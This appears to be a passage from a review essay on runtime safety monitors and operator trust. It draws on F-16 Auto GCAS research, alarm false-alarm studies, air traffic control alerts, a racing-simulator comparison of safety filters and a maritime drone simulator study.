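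The pilots accepted a recovery if it used a large part of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Niedober and colleagues argue that the 1.5-second limit applies to all aircraft, because the manoeuvre already accounts for differences in aerodynamics. This is a strong claim, since the limit comes from pilots who were deliberately diving at the ground, and airline passengers might want a recovery to start much sooner.

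The engineers call the interval the nuisance budget, and they used it to allow for errors. The terrain map is slightly wrong, the sensors misplace the aircraft a little, and the real recovery never quite matches the simulated one. The software has to start the recovery slightly earlier to allow for each error. If these margins add up to one second, the recovery begins one second before the last safe moment, and pilots find it timely. If they add up to two, the designers have to choose between annoying pilots and risking a crash. The map and sensors therefore had to be accurate enough that the recovery didn't start earlier than pilots would accept.

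The budget is also why the engineers did not settle for a better warning. Niedober and colleagues cite earlier data showing that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond to a warning and consistently begin a proper recovery. A warning would therefore have to come at least two seconds before the last moment when a recovery can begin, which is early enough to be a nuisance by the pilots' own standard. An automatic recovery doesn't need that reaction time, so it can start later and bother an alert pilot less than a warning would. It also works when the pilot is unconscious.

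### What the pilot sees and controls

Two arrowheads on the head-up display, called chevrons, give the pilot some notice of a recovery. They appear at the sides, pointing towards each other, when the software detects a possible collision, then move inwards and meet when 1.5 seconds remain.

Test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the chevrons helped them anticipate the system, but the pilots disagreed about whether to show the chevrons by default. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that pilots in developmental testing typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those in operational testing wanted them on. Supporters liked being able to pull up before the software did. Opponents worried that pilots would use the chevrons as a gauge for flying closer to the ground.

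The recovery is a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, which pilots already train to fly. The engineers chose a single manoeuvre that they could verify in advance instead of having the software compute the best escape for each situation. The companion system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine manoeuvres. Using only one sacrifices some performance for predictability, and the test pilots liked its familiarity.

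Pilots can also choose how much protection they want. A normal mode has adequate safety buffers for most flying, and a minimum mode shrinks them for low-level flight, which reduces both nuisance interventions and protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn the system off was important in winning pilots' trust. Although the system protects nobody while it is off, a pilot who can switch it off risks less by trying it, and can learn how it behaves on every flight with it on.

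### What pilots reported about their trust

Pilots initially resisted Auto GCAS. Air Force slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2021), from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators, describe "fierce resistance" despite the system's potential to save lives. Joseph Lyons, who has led much of the research on the system, recalls in Air University's *Performance Wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots at first disliked a system that took full control of their aircraft. Research on pilots' trust in Auto GCAS therefore has to explain why they changed their minds.

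The most detailed account comes from Lyons and colleagues, who surveyed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base online, then interviewed them for about 20 to 60 minutes each and looked for common themes. They concluded that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The chevrons, the familiar manoeuvre and knowledge of the system's reliability also contributed to trust. The pilots said the system never acted sooner than they would have themselves.

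Koltai and colleagues describe what appears to be the same group in more detail. It had 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, with a median of 2.5 years' experience with the system. Of those who answered a question about levels of automation, 64% would accept level 7 on a 10-level scale, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least exposure to Auto GCAS gave the lowest ratings. This fits the idea that experience builds acceptance, although pilots who liked the system may also have sought more work on it.

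Some pilots trusted the monitor before they had flown with it because they respected the engineers and managers behind it. Distrust could also arise without first-hand experience. The researchers heard gossip that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it.

Eleven of the test pilots also marked their initial and current trust on a graph of trust against the system's capability, where a diagonal line represented perfect calibration. Most started well below the line and moved close to it with experience. They still undertrusted the system slightly, which the researchers attribute to healthy scepticism. Niedober and colleagues found the same pattern in a parallel study of 15 engineers on the programme.

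The graphs are weaker evidence of calibration than they look. Koltai and colleagues asked for trust as a function of *perceived* capability, so each pilot supplied both coordinates. A pilot who wrongly believed that the system worked at any speed, and trusted it accordingly, would still be on the line. The graphs show whether trust matches a pilot's beliefs about the system, but not whether those beliefs are true. Participants also marked their starting point from memory, in some cases years later.

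Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that pilots who had helped to develop the system may have been biased in its favour, and that their data came from before deployment. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* partly fills that gap by analysing a survey of 142 operational, active-duty F-16 pilots. It uses a model in which people adopt technology they find useful and easy to use. Perceived usefulness was strongly related to use of the system. Ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness, which is unsurprising because pilots barely have to operate the system.

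About 12% of the pilots surveyed, or roughly 17 people, had experienced an activation. The others must have based their trust on training, reputation, the chevrons and long periods in which nothing happened. Those are reasonable grounds for believing that the system seldom interferes, but much weaker grounds for personally judging that it will act when needed. The survey's usefulness result also measures acceptance, and a pilot can accept a system while misunderstanding what it covers.

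After deploying Auto-GCAS, the Air Force began a field study that was planned to run for four years, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's semi-structured interviews with operational F-16 pilots. It concludes that pilots generally received the system well and "trusted appropriately". Pilots pointed to the lives it had saved, remained somewhat sceptical, and tended to attribute faults to hardware.

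This is the engineers' best evidence that operational pilots' trust was justified as well as high. But "appropriately" is the researchers' judgement, based on what pilots told them. The pilots' sensible reasons support that judgement, but a more direct test would compare what pilots expect the system to do in a range of situations with what it actually does. The habit of blaming hardware also needs checking against what actually happened. It is sound reasoning if the hardware was at fault, but it could also keep trust in the software high despite evidence that should lower it.

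In the same body of research, Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes the system will always intervene might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool, a form of risk compensation. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system would change how pilots fly, and one had flown "lower more comfortably" with it. Ho and colleagues then found in the field that the chevrons could change operational flying. The designers had intended no such change, though this evidence does not measure how often pilots fly lower.

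### The safety record and the 98% figure

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, and an automatic voice warning to pull up sounded in the cockpit. As the instructor made his third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor told Shapiro that he did not know whether the student or the software had flown the recovery until they watched the head-up display recording.

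The rescue was the fourth the Air Force credited to the system. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s carried it, and Shapiro cites a forecast that it would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the fleet's remaining service life. The Air Force Research Laboratory's latest count, on an undated page written no earlier than 2019, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The system has therefore already saved more lives than forecast.

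The test record is also good. Shapiro reports 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure in the programme that ended in 2010. If the trials were independent and typical of real use, this record would put the failure rate below about 0.2% per fly-up with 95% confidence. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, because test crews plan their dives and repeat them. Shapiro also does not define a failure. Still, the record is strong evidence that the recovery works reliably when engineers deliberately trigger it.

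The best-known figure for Auto GCAS is 98%, but sources define it differently. Lyons and colleagues first give it as the share of historical incidents that the designers intended the system to prevent, then as the reliability that test pilots had experienced. Niedober and colleagues refer to tests showing that the system would prevent 98% of collisions. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that it "can prevent" 98% of fatalities from controlled flight into terrain. None of these is a success rate measured in squadron service.

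That rate is the number of saves divided by the number of times a protected aircraft was about to hit the ground, including any times it did. The public count gives only the saves, so it lacks a denominator, which is the same fault Mapes found in the earlier accident study.

Even if the 11 saved aircraft were the only ones that needed saving, that record would not confirm a 98% success rate, because a true rate of 76% would still produce 11 successes in a row about one time in 20. Confirming 98% at the same level of confidence would take about 149 saves without a miss, far more than anyone expects over the life of the fleet. The 98% figure may well be right, but for the foreseeable future the evidence for it will have to come from analysis of past accidents and from testing.

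The 98% figure also applies to only one kind of accident. By the laboratory's own figures, that kind accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and Auto GCAS could prevent 98% of those, or about 73.5% of the total. Nearly all of the remaining deaths would come from causes the system doesn't cover. A pilot who takes the 98% to cover all crashes has made an error of functional specificity.

### From pilots to autonomous controllers

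The primary controller in Auto GCAS is a human pilot. This makes a large difference to trust, although engineers can treat it as a detail because the monitor checks the aircraft's path regardless of who is flying.

Pilots found the recovery timely because it came after the moment when they would have pulled up themselves. A person supervising an autonomous aircraft from the ground does not feel the dive and has no such moment in mind. Engineers could run new trials to find out what supervisors regard as too early, but they cannot assume that the nuisance budget will still be 1.5 seconds, or that supervisors will agree with one another.

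When a monitor overrides a learned controller, it may also have exposed a defect in the software, which then regains control and may repeat the error a minute later. By contrast, when Auto GCAS rescues a pilot who has passed out, it reveals an already known human limit, and control returns to a trained person who is strongly motivated to avoid the ground. Overrides of a learned controller could become a routine part of every flight, whereas most of the surveyed F-16 pilots had never experienced an override.

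The off switch is also harder to copy in an autonomous aircraft. A pilot who disables Auto GCAS flies as fighter pilots did for decades before the system existed, but a supervisor who disables an autonomous aircraft's monitor may be removing the only part that engineers were able to verify. Yet if designers leave out the switch, they lose one of the features that helped pilots accept Auto GCAS.

There is little direct evidence on how runtime monitors affect human trust. The maritime simulator study by Agbeyibor and colleagues paired an automated pilot with a safety filter, but it could not isolate the filter's effect on trust.

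Engineers can argue that a fighter pilot, like a neural network, is a controller that nobody can verify. Pilots misjudge, take risks and lose consciousness, and Auto GCAS protects them without any model of how they think. If a monitor can justify trust in an aircraft flown by someone who may be unconscious, it should be able to do so for one flown by a neural network. Fighter pilots were also hard to convince, because they prize control and seldom expect to need rescuing. Most of what changed their minds came from the monitor's design and testing: it intervenes late, uses a simple manoeuvre and has a long test record. Engineers can do the same work for other machines. A working monitor also recovers the aircraft however much or little the pilot trusts it.

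This reply is largely right about protection, provided that the new monitor covers the hazards the new controller creates. It is less convincing about trust. F-16 pilots could check the system against their own skill, knew some of the people who had built it, and could watch a recording of it saving a fellow pilot. A passenger in a driverless car has none of these advantages. The claim that the monitor protects people whatever they think of it also assumes that they leave it on. F-16 pilots left theirs on, but it almost never intervened unnecessarily. Such a low rate of unnecessary interventions would be much harder to achieve with an autonomous controller that keeps reaching its limits.

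## The case that interventions reduce trust

Operators can supervise a protected system for hours without noticing that it has a monitor. They notice the monitor mainly when it brakes, turns or takes the controls, usually while they are trying to do something else. Critics of monitors argue that if many of these interruptions seem needless or clumsy, operators will come to distrust the monitor even if it prevents a great deal of harm.

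The benefits are much harder to see. When Auto GCAS rescued the unconscious student over Arizona, the recording left little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Most interventions are less clear. A car that brakes by itself and then doesn't crash looks the same whether or not the braking was necessary. A driver who was confident of getting round the bend will probably conclude that the braking was unnecessary.

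*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) notes that lane-keeping assistance reduces lane departures but can make a car bounce between the lane markings. Some drivers lose confidence in it and turn it off, even though it works.

### Why most interventions can be unnecessary

When unsafe decisions are rare, even an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the times it intervenes. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the primary controller's decisions is unsafe, and that the monitor stops 99% of unsafe decisions but also 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 decisions, it stops 99 of the 100 unsafe ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. The operator sees 1,098 interventions, of which only 99, or about 9%, were needed.

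In general, if a share $p$ of decisions is unsafe, and the monitor trips on a share $h$ of unsafe decisions and a share $f$ of safe ones, the share of interventions that are needed is

$$\frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}.$$

Statisticians call this the positive predictive value. In the example, catching every unsafe decision would raise this value only from 9.0% to 9.1%, because most interventions are responses to safe decisions. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half of the interventions to be needed.

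Improving the primary controller reduces the share of interventions that are needed. If only 1 decision in 10,000 were unsafe, the monitor would still intervene about 1,010 times in 100,000 decisions, but fewer than 1% of those interventions would be needed. The protected system would be safer, but its operator would have more reason to regard each intervention as a mistake.

The operator's count of needless interventions may differ from these figures. A real monitor's false alarms tend to cluster near the safety limits, where the operator can often see some danger and may welcome the help. But the operator will also count some of the 99 necessary interventions as nuisances.

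Real alarm systems can do worse than the example. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of short-term conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close, in upper airspace over West Africa. Expert reviewers classified 313 of the 315 alerts (99.4%) as false, so a controller who dismissed every alert would have been wrong only twice. Both technical faults and the rarity of real conflicts contributed to this rate.

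### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Research on alarms follows the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer in dividing an operator's response into two behaviours. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is staying hands-off while the alarm is silent. An operator who complies but does not rely responds to every alarm and also keeps checking for dangers the alarm may have missed.

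In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. An operator of the hypothetical monitor would have good reason to doubt any single intervention, since only 9% are needed, but could rely on the monitor almost completely when it does not intervene, since only one of those 98,902 decisions is unsafe.

People do not keep compliance and reliance entirely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 undergraduates use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range. The gauge failed in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure.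 The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

Participants whose alarm often went off when nothing was wrong were worse at telling failures from normal readings than those with the miss-prone alarm or no alarm at all. They reported a failure after 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, so they were evidently responding to the alarm by checking the gauge, though not always accurately.

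False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm that gave them never missed a failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Yet when the alarm was silent and nothing was wrong, they did worse at the joystick task than participants with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Misses had a narrower effect. Participants with the miss-prone alarm responded every time it sounded, but were less willing to accept its silence.

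Each alarm in the experiment made only one kind of error. When experimenters later gave 60 students cues that could produce both false alarms and misses, false alarms again weakened reliance, and misses did not reduce compliance. The pattern may well extend to runtime monitors. If so, an operator annoyed by false alarms may stop believing that all is well when the monitor is silent.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found that a moderate number of false alarms can be worth accepting. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, a basic alert produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters. In the second, a more sensitive setting produced 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

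With the more sensitive alert, pilots took about a second longer to respond under some conditions, a mild version of the "cry wolf" effect. But they were much better at identifying conflicts, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. The better tracking fits the idea that fewer misses let pilots spend less time checking the traffic display. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully account for the size of the gain in detection, which is harder to explain because the two alerts were about equally good at separating conflicts from harmless traffic.

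About 70% of the more sensitive alerts were true, compared with 56% in the study by Dixon and colleagues, which may partly explain why the results differ. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their recommendation to systems in which fewer than half of the alerts are true. Their experiments therefore offer little reassurance about a monitor when only 9% of its interventions are needed.

A runtime monitor also differs from an alarm in that it acts without waiting for the operator to comply, so an operator's distrust does not delay its response to danger. Low compliance instead means fighting the controls, overriding the intervention or turning the monitor off.

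These experiments also measured behaviour, not trust. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. This may not hold in every setting. In a mine-detection experiment where participants got advice from both a person and a machine, the machine's false alarm rate did not affect their trust in it.

### False alarms in air traffic control

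Air traffic controllers are a good test of whether false alarms inevitably teach people to ignore alarms, because they work for years with automated alerts, many of them false. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took and whether the aircraft came too close to each other.

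Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not ignore true alerts or respond to them late more often, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often. The researchers concluded that "cry-wolf appeared to be absent". Controllers had often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded.

This is good evidence against a simple rule that false alarms make people stop responding, but weaker evidence that the controllers trusted the alerts. A controller who thought the alerts were useless would produce the same record by spotting conflicts on the radar and resolving them early. Five facilities are also too few to reveal a modest relationship between false alerts and slow responses.

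*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers in en-route centres, approach control and towers did not respond to most alerts. This is evidence of distrust only if the alerts deserved a response. Many were very brief, and controllers may have been right to ignore them.

Air traffic controllers also have a good independent view of the danger, which many supervisors of autonomous machines lack. They can glance at two radar tracks and decide whether an alert is right. A person supervising a learned controller may have no such check and may have to judge the monitor by how often it interrupts.

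### What fighter pilots objected to

Fighter pilots expected the problem in a system they had not yet used. After the Air Force had put the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) into service, researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots at operational bases about two future technologies. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, a companion to Auto GCAS, would prevent fighters from hitting each other. An autonomous wingman would be an uncrewed aircraft that flies itself and takes high-level orders from the lead pilot. Each pilot read a description of both and named the biggest barrier to trusting each one.

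Pilots' main worries about automatic air collision avoidance were interference and reliability. They did not want the system to stop them from deliberately getting close to other aircraft, as they do in training, in practice dogfights and when inspecting another aircraft for battle damage. They worried that an automatic manoeuvre in close formation could steer one aircraft into another. Some doubted the data links between aircraft, especially with aircraft that did not carry the system. F-22 pilots also feared that it could put them at a disadvantage in combat.

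The objection about interference has a sound basis. A pilot has almost no reason to fly within a second or two of hitting the ground, so a ground collision monitor can leave nearly all normal flying alone. The 1.5-second nuisance budget for Auto GCAS relied on this. But fighter pilots routinely fly near other aircraft, so an air collision monitor has to distinguish a dangerous approach from a great many close but deliberate ones. This makes the base-rate problem particularly hard.

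Pilots' objections to the autonomous wingman were broader. They expected it to add to an already heavy workload and were uneasy about the lack of a human decision-maker in its cockpit. They also questioned its reliability and its ability to adapt to unexpected situations, and mentioned hacking, accountability and the risk that it would fly into them. These are mostly doubts about a primary controller's judgement, so they provide little evidence about the effect of interventions. They do suggest that a collision-avoidance monitor would address only a small part of what pilots dislike about the wingman.

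The interviews show what pilots expected, and a question about the biggest barrier to trust was bound to produce objections. Pilots also saw benefits, and many could accept air collision avoidance as a last resort if it was highly reliable and hardly ever interfered. After the interviews, most of them had a chance to discuss the system with an expert, and the researchers recall that a video of a successful high-speed test raised pilots' trust almost at once. That is an anecdote, but it suggests that some of the distrust came from unfamiliarity and could change.

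### Two safety filters on a racing circuit

Oh and colleagues, at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, ran the most direct test of how people respond to different kinds of intervention. They describe it as the first systematic investigation of the interaction between human operators and safety filters. The maritime simulator study by Agbeyibor and colleagues was smaller and had only one filter.

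The 83 participants were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through the university, and most had little or no racing experience. They drove a simulated racing car around the Silverstone circuit with one opponent to overtake, using a real steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that did not move. Twenty-nine drove with a last-resort filter, 29 with a smooth filter, and 25 with no filter. The researchers balanced the groups by self-reported skill.

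Both filters used the same neural network to estimate how much safety margin remained before the car left the track or hit the opponent. The last-resort filter did nothing until the estimated margin reached zero, then replaced the driver's commands entirely, like the Simplex switch. The smooth filter required each command $u$ in state $x$ to satisfy

$$Q(x,u) \ge 0.7\,V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the present margin, assuming the best possible driving from that point on, and $Q(x,u)$ is the margin left if the car carries out the command and then drives as well as possible. A command could therefore use up at most 30% of the margin in one control step, and there were 30 steps a second. If the driver's command would use more, the filter blended in just enough of the emergency manoeuvre to meet the limit. This approximates the smallest possible change to the driver's input. Because a neural network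 only estimates the margin, neither filter came with a proof of safety.

Each participant drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with the assigned filter or none, then five more without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told everyone, including those who would receive no help, that an AI might help them. Arrows on the screen showed when and how a filter was changing the driver's commands. After each session, participants rated the drive on five-point scales.

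The table compares the smooth filter with the two alternatives in the middle session. It shows the direction of a difference only if the difference was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Smooth filter compared with no filter | Smooth filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
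| All failures | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | Higher | No significant difference |
| Size of changes to the driver's commands | Not applicable | Smaller |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Stronger |
| Jerkiness of the car's motion | No significant difference | Lower |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Stronger |
| Satisfaction with the drive | Higher | Higher |
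| Trust in the AI assistant | Higher | No significant difference |

The smooth filter reduced failures to almost zero. It had no clear effect on collisions, but this may be partly because unassisted drivers often tried to overtake in unsuitable places and ran off the track before they could hit anyone.

Drivers with the last-resort filter felt less in control of the car than they had in their first session without any help. Drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control, even though it intervened more often, for 30.3% of the session compared with 19.7%. The smooth filter changed drivers' commands by less, with an average of 0.184 against 0.305 on a measure that combines steering, throttle and brake.

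Comfort followed the same pattern. The smooth filter produced less jerky motion and smaller jumps between successive commands, and drivers rated the ride as smoother. Participants could not feel the car move, so their ratings were based on what they saw on the screen and felt through the wheel. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter did not compromise agency or comfort compared with no filter. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the unassisted group had the highest average ratings for both, and the study may have been too small to confirm a modest loss.

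Satisfaction was higher with the smooth filter than with either alternative. Participants reported how happy they were with the race, so their answers probably reflect fewer crashes as well as the quality of the interventions.

### Which of the results concern trust

Feeling in control, enjoying a smooth ride and being satisfied with a race may all influence trust, but they are different from trust. A passenger can trust a train without controlling it, for example. Confidence in driving safely is closer to trust, but it combines trust in the filter with drivers' confidence in their own skill.

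Only two statements, which formed a pair, were directly about trust. One was that the driver trusted the AI assistant to keep them safe, and the other was that the driver felt uneasy about whether it would cause an accident. Oh and colleagues call this measure trustworthiness, although it records trust. Its advantage over most trust questionnaires is that it covers trust in the monitor specifically, because the human was the primary controller and the assistant was the monitor.

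Trust ratings were significantly higher for the smooth filter than in the group without a filter. But members of that group were rating an assistant they did not have. Ratings for the last-resort filter fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers trusted the last-resort filter less because it disregarded their input and was hard to predict. This is plausible, but the study does not establish it. Responses to the two statements about predictability were so inconsistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.175, where 0.7 is the usual minimum) that the statements cannot have measured the same thing. The finding that drivers considered the filter unpredictable is therefore poorly supported.

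The study does not show that drivers trusted the two filters equally either. With 29 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller but real loss of trust from abrupt interventions. Still, one filter took over the controls for about a fifth of the session, and drivers found it jerky. The lack of a detectable loss of trust even then is some evidence against the claim that interruptions quickly destroy trust.

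### How far better interventions answer the objection

Supporters of monitors can reply that the problem is badly timed or abrupt interventions, which engineers can fix. The racing study supports this for the experience of driving. Both filters used the same estimate of danger, and drivers preferred the one that intervened more often but more gently. The number of interventions is therefore not all that matters, and a designer who makes interventions rarer but harsher may be mistaken.

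The support is much weaker for trust because the crucial comparison between the two filters was not significant. The study also can't separate the effects of timing and abruptness, because the smooth filter acted both earlier and more gently. Participants spent only ten minutes with a filter, and the study did not measure whether they would have chosen to keep it on, which is the decision that matters most if nuisance interventions build up over months.

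Gentler intervention also has a drawback. When Oh and colleagues tested ten settings of the smooth filter with an automated driver, the settings that made the ride smoother changed the driver's commands more overall. They had chosen 0.7 for the study after trying the filter themselves, and in this later test it gave a good balance between a smooth ride and small changes to the driver's commands. An expert driver might prefer a different balance from a novice who keeps missing the braking point.

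F-16 pilots came to accept Auto GCAS, a last-resort system, which seems to contradict the racing results. The difference is probably how often people experience the intervention. F-16 pilots experience it so rarely that its abruptness hardly matters, and they value being free to fly as they like until the last moment. The novice drivers were constantly at the limit. They might have accepted the last-resort filter's abruptness if it had intervened once in their career and saved their life.

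This makes air collision avoidance a harder case than either. Its pilots often work close to the limit, as the racing drivers did, but they are experts who do so on purpose. A smooth filter would begin to resist them during a deliberate close approach, which is the interference they complained about. A last-resort system would intervene later, but it would need very accurate information about both aircraft to still prevent real collisions. Changing the form of the intervention does not remove this problem, so engineers would also have to reduce the false alarm rate through better sensors, better data links or knowledge of what the pilot intends to do.

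## The case that a monitor makes people trust too much

If engineers removed nearly every nuisance intervention, operators would supervise a system that rarely interrupts them and rarely fails. They would have good reason to trust it, but little practice at noticing when they shouldn't. Critics argue that a monitor is most dangerous at this point, because people stop taking the precautions they took before they had it.

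Critics describe three different problems. Complacency means people watch the system less. Risk compensation means they act more boldly because they feel protected, for example by flying lower or following the car in front more closely. Misunderstood coverage means they expect protection from hazards the monitor does not cover. After an accident, all three can look like the same overreliance, but different observations would identify each one.

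| Problem | What a researcher would observe | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The operator checks less often and notices a planted failure late, but gives the same commands as before | A lighter workload |
| Risk compensation | The operator gives bolder commands but checks as often as before | Hiding from the operator that the monitor is on |
| Misunderstood coverage | The operator gives wrong answers about what the monitor prevents, and relaxes only about those hazards | Correct information about coverage |

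A safety filter makes risk compensation easier to measure, because its log can hold both the command the operator gave and the one the machine received. The machine's path alone would be misleading, because a driver who brakes later with a filter than without one has become bolder, even if the filter corrects the late braking every time and the car moves exactly as before.

The problems can also occur together. A driver who wrongly thinks emergency braking works at any speed may look away and also speed up. Researchers could separate the causes by testing what people believe about the monitor, then telling half of those who are mistaken how it works. Any inattention or boldness that remained in the corrected group would need another explanation.

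### Complacency and rare failures

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review attributes complacency largely to how people divide their attention. On this account, an operator who cares about safety can still neglect a monitor because other work needs doing and the monitored task seems to be going well.

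The review also covers automation bias, in which people give too much weight to an imperfect decision aid. They overlook problems the aid doesn't flag, or follow its incorrect advice. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied what happens when automation fails for the first time after working correctly many times, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They distinguished incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency. A runtime monitor that fails silently is a case of missing advice. The operator has no bad recommendation to question and must notice that something that should have happened did not.

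An operator with a very reliable monitor might not see that first failure for years. If a monitor fails silently once in 10,000 hours on average, an operator who works with it for 1,000 hours a year has about a 61% chance of going five years without a failure. Experimenters can't wait that long, so they have to make failures far more common than in service. Their participants may therefore be more alert than real operators.

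Complacency is also hard to separate from a more general loss of involvement. Agbeyibor and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which full automation caused more problems than partial automation, which in turn caused more than manual control. People who take no part in a decision may understand the situation less well even if they keep looking at the screen.

### The Georgia Tech simulator study

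In a maritime simulator study published in 2024, Agbeyibor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested these concerns with a real safety filter. The participants were not trained crews; of the 27 described in the companion presentation, 22 had no flight experience and one held a pilot's licence.

The main paper reports recruiting 28 people, but its results fit 27. It describes 70% of participants as male and 22% as female, which matches the 19 men and 6 women in the presentation (the other two were non-binary). It also reports pass rates of 70.3% and 44.4% on two questions, and 44.4% is 12 out of 27 but is impossible with 28 people. Most likely, one recruit dropped out or produced no usable data.

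Each participant flew eight missions, two with each of four versions of the automated pilot. One of the two had a low workload of 10 ships, and the other had a high workload of 20 faster ships. The researchers varied the order of the missions to balance the effects of practice and fatigue.

Two of the versions are directly relevant to overtrust. In Waypoint mode, the aircraft followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to reroute it around the armed ships. In Collision Avoidance mode, the software planned a path around the ships' weapons zones, and a control barrier function corrected commands that would have taken the aircraft into one. In both modes, the participant had to get the aircraft close enough to classify each ship while keeping the aircraft out of range of the armed ones.

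With 10 ships, participants took almost no damage in either mode. With 20, damage rose in Waypoint mode but stayed low for most participants in Collision Avoidance mode. Missions took longer with collision avoidance, which most participants blamed on the automated pilot's wide turns, sluggish manoeuvring and inflexible search pattern.

Agbeyibor and colleagues combined damage $D$ and mission time $T$ into a single score,

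$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D}{D_{\max}} + \frac{T}{T_{\max}}\right),$$

where $D_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$ are the worst damage and the longest time of any participant. They concluded that the safety benefit outweighed the delay when both counted equally. That weighting is debatable. A mission with no damage that took 90% of the longest time would score 0.55, whereas one with 30% of the worst damage that took half the longest time would score 0.60. Few people on board would prefer the second mission. The researchers acknowledge that the right balance depends on whether the aircraft carries a crew.

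Scores also varied less with collision avoidance. At high workload, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 in Waypoint mode. Agbeyibor and colleagues take this to suggest that a filter can ensure a minimum standard even from the least skilled operator. But the interquartile range leaves out the worst quarter of missions, where a rare filter failure would show up.

Participants' gaze did not differ significantly between the two modes. That doesn't rule out complacency, because they could have stopped supervising the aircraft without looking away from the control station.

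The interviews, which lasted 3 to 14 minutes, offer more hints of excessive trust. Participants liked the ease of mind that collision avoidance gave them, and many said it let them hand over navigation and concentrate on classifying ships. The designers intended this, but complacency would also begin this way. Participants disliked the automated pilot's lack of transparency and its slow response to their commands. Two participants unfamiliar with AI interpreted its movements as deliberate suggestions or as steps towards its own goals, although it had no such abilities.

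### When the filter found no solution

The safety filter had a separate barrier constraint for each enemy ship and needed a single command that satisfied all of them. The design worked as long as the ships were far enough apart that only one constraint restricted the aircraft at a time. With 20 moving ships, more than one constraint sometimes restricted it at once.

In a simplified example, an aircraft's turn command $u$ ranges from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). A ship on the left requires the aircraft to turn right with $u \ge 0.3$, and a ship on the right requires it to turn left with $u \le -0.2$. The aircraft could easily avoid either ship alone, but no command satisfies both constraints. Checking each constraint separately would not reveal the conflict.

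In the study, the automated pilot gave no warning when this happened. The aircraft flew on into the weapons zone, and participants who did not reroute it took damage. This was a miss, because weapons zones were the hazard that the filter covered. So even a participant who understood the filter's coverage perfectly could have been taken by surprise.

Better design could have made these failures less harmful. Solvers normally return a status code when they fail, so the software could have used it to sound an alarm. It could also have switched to a backup manoeuvre, as Hobbs and colleagues recommend. Neither would have guaranteed safety, because there may be no safe path left by the time the constraints conflict. But an alarm would at least have warned participants that they now had to avoid the ships themselves.

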